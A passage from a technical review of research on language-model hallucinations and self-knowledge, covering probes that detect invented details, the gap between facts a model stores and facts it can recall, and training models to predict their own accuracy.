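Cheang and colleagues tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide related evidence from smaller and larger models in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They generated profiles of 20,000 invented people and linked surnames to attributes such as birth city. With probability $\rho$, a person had the attribute their surname predicted; otherwise, it was random. They trained small models on half the people and used the other half to test how well detectors work.

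When $\rho$ was 0, some detectors worked well. As it rose towards 0.9, most of them performed much worse, including probes on the hidden states. Fine-tuning the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective. Models with a billion parameters were no less affected than models with 100 million.

These models had stored nothing about the unfamiliar people, so they reconstructed their answers from a general pattern. Such an answer can be as confident as a recalled one if the pattern is strong enough. The confidence is partly justified, since a model that follows the surname when $\rho$ is 0.9 will be right at least 90% of the time, but the detector cannot identify the people who are exceptions to the pattern.

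Wang, Dong and colleagues proved a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler kind of learner. In their set-up, some regions of the data follow a pattern 99% of the time and the rest have no pattern. Given enough data, a learner that generalises well becomes confident throughout the patterned regions, even on cases it has never seen, so no fixed confidence threshold can separate those cases from the training examples. A threshold can easily separate them if the learner only memorises its examples, but that learner can't answer anything new.

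For real models, the researchers used questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and measured how often the entities in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detection method got worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest of five overlap groups. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave more confident and more consistent answers when the overlap was high. The researchers could not probe these two models' hidden states through their public interfaces, so the evidence for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 comes only from their outputs.

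Overlap in Wikipedia is only a rough measure of the associations a model has learned. But these results make it unlikely that the problem is limited to models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They also fit the work on overshadowing, the error of recalling a more common fact in place of a rarer one, which larger models make more often.

### Invented details in long answers

The most successful probes to date seem to contradict these findings. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate the probability that each token in a long answer is part of a hallucination. The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which picked out names, dates, citations and other entities in the answers and searched the web for support.

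One example is an answer by Llama 3.1 8B about *Riley v. California*, a US Supreme Court case on searches of mobile phones. The model gave the correct citation and petitioner, but the wrong date for a shooting. It also named a victim "Jonathan M. Madero", who is called Webster in the sources, and specified a BlackBerry Curve 8330, although no phone model appears in the sources.

This table shows AUROCs for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while the LoRA probe also trains small adapters inside it. The last column gives the best of three measures based on the model's uncertainty.

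| Test | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Trivia questions | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

These results show that hidden states can reveal invented details much better than output uncertainty does, at least in long answers. But Obeso and colleagues did not sort errors by their link to the subject, so we can't tell how well the probes detect associated errors. Their prompts asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, which pushes a model beyond what it has stored. A victim's name or a phone model invented in response is probably a detached error. If their LoRA probe scored 0.93 on detached errors and 0.69 on associated ones, like the best probes on Llama-3-8B, it would still score 0.90 overall in a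 test where one error in eight was associated.

The labels may also favour a signal that tracks how obscure a detail is. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or found too little information, so a true but obscure detail could get the same label as an invented one. When they inserted 904 known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

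In another test, probes attached to one model detected hallucinations in other models' text nearly as well as in that model's own text, typically within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. The signal therefore doesn't depend on access to the process that produced the answer. Obeso and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes capture general features of factuality. But when a model reads "Jonathan M. Madero" in an answer about Riley, the probe may also be detecting that the model has no stored link between the two, and other models probably lack that link too.

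The mathematics result is harder to explain through recall, since these problems don't depend on facts about named people or places. The probes may also detect something more general, possibly uncertainty or a signal that a step is wrong. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe did no better on mathematics than measuring how much sampled answers disagreed in meaning (0.85 for both).

The LoRA probe had an AUROC of 0.90, but it caught only 72% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to stop a model partway through answering a SimpleQA question and make it decline. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

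### Being uncertain and being wrong

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, separated errors by how confident the model was. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities $p_i$ that a model gave to the four options,

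$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i.$$

They called the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and left out the rest. They then searched a sparse autoencoder's latents for those that were more active in one group than another:

- **Uncertainty latents** were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones.
- **Incorrectness latents** were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones.
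- **Mixed latents** were more active in both comparisons.

Comparing confident right answers with confident wrong ones comes closest to Cheang and colleagues' test on associated errors, because both kinds of answer look confident from outside. In Llama, Patel and colleagues found 255 latents linked only to incorrectness. These latents predicted correctness at close to chance level, and switching them off one at a time had almost no effect on the model's accuracy.

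Mixed latents were more useful. Three of them, all from layer 18 of Llama, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. If the model answered only when these latents indicated at least a 60% chance of being right, it would answer 53% of all questions, and its accuracy would rise from 62% to 81%. But the entropy of the model's final answer predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805. The three latents provide a similar signal earlier in the computation, but they add no evidence that the model represents truth separately from uncertainty.

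In another experiment, Patel and colleagues switched off 55 mixed latents in Llama at once. The model became far more confident, with the average entropy of its answers falling from 0.82 to 0.21, but its accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%.

The evidence against a separate incorrectness signal is limited. Patel and colleagues did not correct for the number of latents they tested, so some of the 255 may be chance findings. Only 7.5% stayed in the same category when they split the answers at the median entropy instead. A signal could also be spread over many latents, or appear only when a model writes a free answer. And a confident error on a multiple-choice question could come from faulty reasoning rather than stored knowledge about a subject.

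### Inventions that a model has memorised

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that the stored associations behind wrong answers can come from a model's own reasoning as well as from training text. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which makes a whole response more likely if its final answer is correct, whatever the reasoning contained. For example, a model asked for the world's highest mountain might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, take this back, and then correctly answer "Mount Everest". The reward for that answer also reinforces the false claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona.

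Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families in this way on two sets of factual questions. They extracted false claims from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim as one of the options. If $p$ is the point in training at which the model produced a claim $h$, the memorisation score is

$$m(h) = (\text{average recall of } h \text{ after } p) - (\text{recall of } h \text{ just before the update at } p).$$

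On average, the models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose a false claim after training had reinforced it. For false claims about questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. Claims the model had taken back were reinforced almost as strongly as those it had let stand. The increase generally persisted with longer training.

The effect was strongest for hard questions. The training method, called GRPO, samples several responses to a question and scales each reward by the spread within the group:

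$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Suppose there are eight responses and each correct one earns a reward of 1. If seven are correct, each gets a value of about 0.38. If only one is correct, it gets about 2.65, so training reinforces everything in that response seven times as strongly. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this as a possible explanation. A model's knowledge is also likely to be least reliable on hard questions.

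Reinforcing the false claims in training also made the models less likely to reject them. When "None of the above" was the correct option, they chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after the reinforcement. For false claims from questions outside the training set, the rejection rate did not change consistently.

An increase of about five points is modest, and a model that picks a claim from a list might not volunteer it in conversation. However, the probability that the models assigned to the false claims as free text also jumped after the update. The problem could also be widespread, since between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim.

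A model can therefore store a claim that it made up and that never appeared in its training documents. Atmakuru and Goyal did not examine hidden states, but Cheang and colleagues' findings suggest that a probe would have a good chance of catching the claim when the model first invents it, because the claim may have little link to its subject. Once training has strengthened that link, the same false claim may look like recall.

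## Facts that are stored but cannot be reached

A model may answer a question wrongly because its weights hold nothing about the fact, or because it has stored the fact but failed to produce it for that particular question. Even a perfect detector of wrong answers would not show which of these happened, and neither would a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong.

In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on questions from one field cut its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The model may therefore have kept many facts that it stopped stating. This evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmarks test different facts. Stronger evidence requires testing the same fact in several ways.

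### Five profiles for one fact

Calderon and colleagues give each model their storage test, which supplies the original Wikipedia passage, and four questions about the fact without the passage. Passing either of the storage test's two tasks is enough to show that the weights hold the fact, but a model that knows the fact should answer all four questions correctly.

The researchers asked each model the four questions with and without thinking, which is text the model generates before its final answer. They never allowed thinking in the storage test, because a model might then work out an answer it had not stored. The combinations give five profiles, shown here for the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

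| Profile | Completes the passage with "the Boardwalk" | Answers all four questions without thinking | Answers all four with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

A model that uses thinking to recall the fact might first write down what it remembers of Oasis's early days in Manchester, and then recall the name of the club. A model that infers the fact might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. It would reach the same answer without having stored anything about that gig.

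### What 13 models store and recall

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile, with 2,150 facts and ten questions about each: the two storage tasks, the four open questions and four multiple-choice questions. An automated pipeline took the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and discarded any that seemed easy to guess or had more than one right answer. The researchers tested 13 models and collected more than 4 million answers. The table gives the share of facts with each profile for six of the models.

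| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 1.0% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 0.4% | 56.7% |
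| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26 to 34% of all the facts despite encoding them, and with thinking they still fail to recall 11 to 12%. Gemini 3 Pro encodes nearly seven in eight of the facts it does not know even with thinking. The smallest models fail mostly because they never stored the fact. As the Gemma models grow, encoding failures drop from 85% to 23%, but recall failures become more common, since a model can only fail to recall what it has stored.

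Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with those from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Models of this size may therefore be less accurate on rare facts largely because they fail to recall them. In small models such as Gemma 3 4B, the gap in encoding is much larger.

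The direction of the question matters too. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. If success in the two directions were independent, it would pass all four for about 61% of those facts. It passed all four for about 65%, so it is only slightly more likely to get from the club to the band when it can get from the band to the club. Rephrasing a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

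In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and struggle only to recall it in reverse. They may be right, but a model that had only partly stored the link could also pass the multiple-choice test, because choosing among four bands takes 2 bits of information, while naming one out of a thousand takes about 10.

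### Whether the test measures storage

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the two are defined. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any task about a fact, with or without the passage, and each result was independent. It would pass at least one of two storage tasks 99% of the time, but all four questions only 66% of the time. That would look like a large recall problem even though no task was harder than another. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it still widens the gap.

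The strict standard also counts some fairly useful models as failing. In the larger models, 40 to 50% of the facts counted as not known failed only on the reverse questions. For example, someone who asked where Oasis first played would have got the right answer, even though the model failed the reverse question.

A more serious doubt is that the passage, typically about 100 words long, could let the model infer the fact instead of recalling it. One passage about the Scottish band Love and Money stops just before the bassist's name, after giving the city, the year and the names of three other members. A model might work out the bassist's name by combining these details with other things it knows about the Glasgow music scene.

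The filters against guessable answers and the ban on thinking reduce this risk. The strongest models also encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the required share of right answers from half to 99%, which makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation. But a model that reliably inferred the answers would also pass the higher threshold. A direct check would use passages about events after a model's training data ended, because any success there must come from inference.

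A passage can also complete a fact that the weights hold only in part. If the weights narrow a birthplace to four cities and the passage rules out three, the model will pass the storage test, even though without the passage it would have to guess among the four. Calderon and colleagues would call this a recall failure, but more thinking would help only if the model could supply the missing clue itself.

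The other limit is that the facts come from Wikipedia, which is probably part of every model's training data. Even its least-viewed pages cover subjects that somebody thought worth an article. The researchers chose Wikipedia partly so that small models would have stored some of the facts. The same rate of 95 to 98% can't be assumed for a company's internal records or the page numbers of a little-cited paper. Models got many details wrong even for fairly well-cited papers, and WikiProfile does not show whether they had stored those details.

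### Right answers that never come out

A different way to look for stored facts is to show the model possible answers and read its hidden states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a scoring method $S$, it is the share of pairs in the right order:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with } S(\text{right answer}) > S(\text{wrong answer})}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

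A model has hidden knowledge, by this definition, if a score computed from its hidden states gives a higher $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities.

They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B scored the candidate answers as follows.

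| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
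| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On its own, the model would usually answer "BMW". Asking it to judge each answer worked better, but it still rated "BMW Group" as highly as "Volvo Buses". Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

The probe had the highest $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best score based on output probabilities (57% for Gemma, but only 14% for Llama). The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the test answers. Its positive training examples were the models' first choices, so it is unlikely that the probe just gives higher scores to improbable answers.

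For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the model never generated the correct answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one once the researchers added it. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the samples for a question about a spouse contained more than 200 different answers on average. The weights evidently hold enough information to pick out the correct answers to these questions, although the model almost never generates them.

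Using this knowledge is harder. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included the correct answer. The probe also ranks answers without showing whether any is right. In the Volvo example, even the best answer scored below 0.5, and some answer would still rank first for a model with no information about a bus.

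### Recognition comes before recall

Recognising an answer seems to need less training than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could tell a true statement about the cure from a false one. The models consistently learned to judge statements first, and for a while their judgments were well above chance while their own answers were almost always wrong.

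Forgetting followed a similar pattern. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to give the answer collapsed, while their ability to judge it declined more slowly and levelled off higher. This makes the line between encoded and missing facts look less sharp. A model may first be able to recognise a fact, then complete it in a helpful passage, and finally recall it in answer to a bare question.

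Recognition can also mislead. Davidson and colleagues changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. When asked, the models gave the new answer, but they still accepted the old answer as correct when shown it. Recognition may therefore indicate only that a model once learned the pairing.

### On the tip of the tongue

Similarly, people are sometimes sure they know a word, can describe what it means and may even recall its first letter, but can't produce it. Hearing its first sound often helps them recall it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models an equivalent hint by starting each model's answer with the first token of the correct answer.

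When the answer had at least two tokens, so that the model still had to produce the rest, giving it the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. The share was between 40 and 50% in every model except the three least accurate. Models with 70 billion parameters or more were in this range. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer hints combined. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

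Sok and colleagues tested whether the hint works only by narrowing the options, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. They took questions for which the correct start was not among the model's likely choices. They paired it with a wrong start that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. If the hint only narrowed the options, the model should continue both starts with the same confidence. Four models continued the correct one more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

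So the models had some information about the answer, but their preference was too weak to identify the right start reliably. A search that tried 36 possible first characters with Llama 3.1 8B found a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but it gained little because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start.

The comparison with human memory has limits. A token can be a whole word, so it may reveal much more than a first sound does. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, points out that language models have no separate stage for retrieving the form of a word, as some theories of human speech do. More importantly for self-knowledge, people on the verge of remembering a word feel that they know it, and that feeling makes them keep trying. The experiments on models show that an answer was retrievable, but they don't show that the model had an equivalent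 feeling.

### How thinking brings facts back

Thinking can provide a hint without outside help. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not directly know, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts it did not encode. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which cut the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5.

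In the models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent across the eight samples. More varied answers would not have this effect, though they could help one of several attempts happen to be right. The Gemma models, which the researchers had only prompted to reason step by step, instead became more likely to get a question right at least once and less likely to get it right every time.

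Thinking can help even when a question has no steps to work through, though it is less obvious why. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons by changing the contents of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning before it answered.

One reason reasoning helps is that it gives the model extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. The benefit stopped growing at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

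The second reason is that related facts act as cues. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer. The researchers then extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed the one that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. It answered correctly, but when given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, real facts helped considerably more than filler. The list of kings is a cue like the passage in the storage test, except that the model generated it.

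Developers can train a model to get better at reaching its stored facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions of that kind, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions from Google searches. The reasoning was only slightly longer and did not look consistently better. The correct answer often just appeared earlier. On SimpleQA, a much harder test, accuracy went from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Perhaps the model had stored too few of those facts for better access to matter.

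### When thinking adds errors

A model that generates its own hints can also generate false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On one set of questions, 41.4% of the answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so these gaps overstate the harm from false facts. The researchers therefore also compared true and false reasoning about the same question, and found a smaller difference in the same direction. This difference may be partly noise, because some of the success rates come from as few as ten pieces of reasoning. Choosing only reasoning with no false facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on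 the second, but a model without a search engine can't check its reasoning this way.

Longer thinking can also lead a model to answer questions it should decline. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more thinking did not reduce hallucinations in most of the models tested, and often increased them in OpenAI's models. The additional errors came mainly from questions the models had left unanswered when they thought less. Where hallucinations fell, it was mainly because the model declined to answer more often. These results are compatible with better recall, since longer thinking can turn some refusals into right answers and others into wrong ones.

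### Failed recall and missing facts

How much a model gains by thinking longer depends on why it failed at first. Let $s$ be the share of missed facts that it has stored, $r$ the chance that thinking recovers a stored fact, and $u$ the chance that it produces the right answer to one that is not stored. The chance that thinking helps is

$$s\,r + (1-s)\,u.$$

Gemini 3 Pro has stored about 93% of the WikiProfile facts that it does not directly know. Thinking recovers about 58% of these and 16% of the rest, or about 55% of the missed facts overall. If the questions were about obscure subjects and the model had stored only 10% of the missed facts, the same recovery rates would give about 20%. Thinking would then often lead the model to invent an answer when declining or searching would have been better.

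To choose well, a model needs a signal that distinguishes failing to recall a fact from never having stored it, and most of the detectors discussed so far measure something else. A probe that predicts wrong answers responds to both. A test of whether an answer depends on the subject's name might too, since Cheang and colleagues' detached errors, which hardly depend on the name, could include errors about facts that the model had stored but could not reach with that prompt. Training a model to decline every question it gets wrong when it answers without thinking would have the same flaw, because it would learn to decline questions about facts it has stored.

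Familiarity may be a partial solution, since the scores that Gottesman and Geva's probe reads from a name may track what a model has stored more closely than what it can recall. If so, a model could think for longer when the name is familiar but the answer is uncertain, and decline or search when the name is unfamiliar. But this rule would also make a model think at length about facts it probably never stored about familiar people, such as the name of Barack Obama's first landlord.

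A more precise test would use questions about familiar people that a model gets wrong without thinking. Researchers could sort the questions by whether the model can complete the fact in its original passage, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart from the model's hidden states before it starts thinking. A high score on new questions would show that the hidden states signal failed recall, not just how familiar the name is.

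## What models can report about their own knowledge

A probe that separated failed recall from missing facts would help a researcher, but the person asking the question sees only the model's text. A model's self-knowledge can be divided into three grades. A signal about what the model knows is readable if an outsider can extract it, for example with a probe on the hidden states. It is usable if the model's own behaviour depends on it, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about people whose names it does not recognise. It is reportable if the model can put it into words, for example by stating a 30% chance of being right on questions it gets right 30% of the time.

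Evidence that a model has an internal signal of familiarity doesn't show that the signal affects its behavior, or that the model can report what it knows. The hidden states of the Bielik models separated famous athletes from invented ones, yet the models described nearly all of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the familiarity signal affected refusals more than it affected what the model said it knew. A report can also be accurate without depending on an internal signal. For example, a model may have learned from its training text that language models often get page numbers wrong, and add a warning whenever someone asks for a page number.

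### Training a model to predict its own success

Much of the later work builds on experiments at Anthropic by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer and the options "True" and "False". They recorded the probability it gave to "True". With no worked examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers overall.

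The models were better at judging short answers when they first saw five of their own attempts at the question. In one prompt, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the attempts are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The correct answer, Jefferson, appears twice, and the repetition is itself a clue that it is correct.

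For a question about stored facts, a prediction made before the model answers is more informative than one made afterward, because the model has no proposed answer to inspect. Kadavath and colleagues call this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict the share that were right. The prediction came from an extra output that read the model's hidden state at the end of the question, so P(IK) is a signal the researchers created by training rather than something the model states. They also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

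The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the 52-billion-parameter model could answer from those it could not, measured by AUROC. The second version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming, so the word problems were new to both versions.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
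| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The trivia-trained version could still rank questions from unfamiliar tasks to some extent, but its calibration was often poor. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to almost everything and had a Brier score of 0.43. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Training on story completion as well lowered the score to 0.11, so the information was available to the model, but it had not learned to use it from trivia alone.

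P(IK) also depends on the other text in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it was 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%, although they had trained it only on questions without accompanying text. P(IK) should rise if it is predicting whether the model will answer correctly, but this means that a high P(IK) does not show that the weights hold the fact.

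### What ten models learned from the same kind of training

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what a model learns when researchers train it to predict its own accuracy. They used ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from five multiple-choice data sets covering academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and had either four or ten options. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

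With multiple-choice questions, the researchers could calculate two quantities exactly from the probabilities that a model gives to the $M$ options. Its accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities, the measure of uncertainty that Patel and colleagues used. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. The formula does not mention which option is correct.

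Yax and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters and a probe to predict accuracy from the question and its options, before the model answered. They kept whole topics out of the training data for testing, including philosophy, ophthalmology and easy multiplication.

Before this training, the researchers asked each model to state the percentage chance that its answer was right. Across models and data sets, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.04 with actual accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The comparison exaggerates the effect of training, because the first correlation uses percentages the models wrote and the second uses a probe's predictions. The researchers also gave every model plain text without the chat format, which may have put the chat models at a disadvantage. The adapters that predict accuracy also leave a model unable to answer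 questions, so the method produces a separate detector rather than a chatbot that can state its confidence.

The average of 0.73 hides a difference between medical questions and arithmetic. On medical questions, the confidence of one trained model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency. When the model gave most of its probability to a single wrong option, it predicted high accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected by chance, although its actual accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

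For each model, Yax and colleagues subtracted the correlation between confidence and consistency from the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A positive difference means that confidence follows accuracy more closely than consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
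| Academic subjects or medicine | All five data sets | −0.13 |

Their explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only on questions similar to the training data. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, which closely resembles training topics such as easy addition and harder multiplication. No training topic is that similar to ophthalmology. They checked this explanation on 38,581 test questions, using a separate model to measure how similar in meaning each was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy ($r = 0.49$).

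With a correlation of 0.49, distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Arithmetic may also be a special case, because the number of digits largely indicates how hard a sum is, while medical questions have no comparable sign of difficulty.

The models' confidence began to follow their consistency early in training. Later, on the academic and medical questions, it followed accuracy almost perfectly for questions in the training set, but not for the held-out topics. The models had in effect memorised which training questions they got wrong.

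A probe at the end of the network could copy consistency from the answer probabilities, which the model computes from the same hidden state. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated everything with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. So a model can estimate how concentrated its answers will be well before the final layers. Training also adjusted the layers below the probe, so this does not show that the untrained models already had a usable estimate there.

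Yax and colleagues describe the consistency signal as first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare the accuracy signal to third-person metacognition, which is what an observer could learn from seeing which kinds of question the model gets right.

### Scattered guesses and repeated errors

A consistency signal can detect when a model is guessing, but not when it is consistently wrong. Suppose a multiple-choice test asks where Brenda Johnston and Barack Obama were born, with four cities for each. Suppose also that the model has stored nothing about Johnston, so it spreads its probability over the options, but has a strong, wrong association between Obama's birthplace and Chicago, so it consistently chooses Chicago.

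| Question | Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston (correct answer: Denver) | Portland 0.30, Denver 0.25, Boston 0.25, Atlanta 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Obama (correct answer: Honolulu) | Chicago 0.97, Honolulu 0.01, two others 0.01 each | 0.01 | 0.88 |

For the Johnston question, the entropy is 1.99 bits out of a possible 2, so consistency is almost zero. A model that used consistency as its confidence would rightly decline to answer. For the Obama question, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, so the same model would confidently answer "Chicago", although it is even less likely to be right than on the Johnston question.

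If the model gave 0.97 to Honolulu and 0.01 to Chicago instead of the reverse, its accuracy would rise from 0.01 to 0.97, but its consistency would still be exactly 0.88. No threshold on consistency can therefore separate the two cases. Asking the question a hundred times would not help, because the model would give the same answer almost every time.

This matches Cheang and colleagues' finding that checking whether sampled answers agreed worked much less well on errors that depended heavily on the subject's name. Yax and colleagues' results therefore qualify the hope that training will make models report their errors. On unfamiliar topics, the signal that models learn from such training seems to miss their most confident errors.

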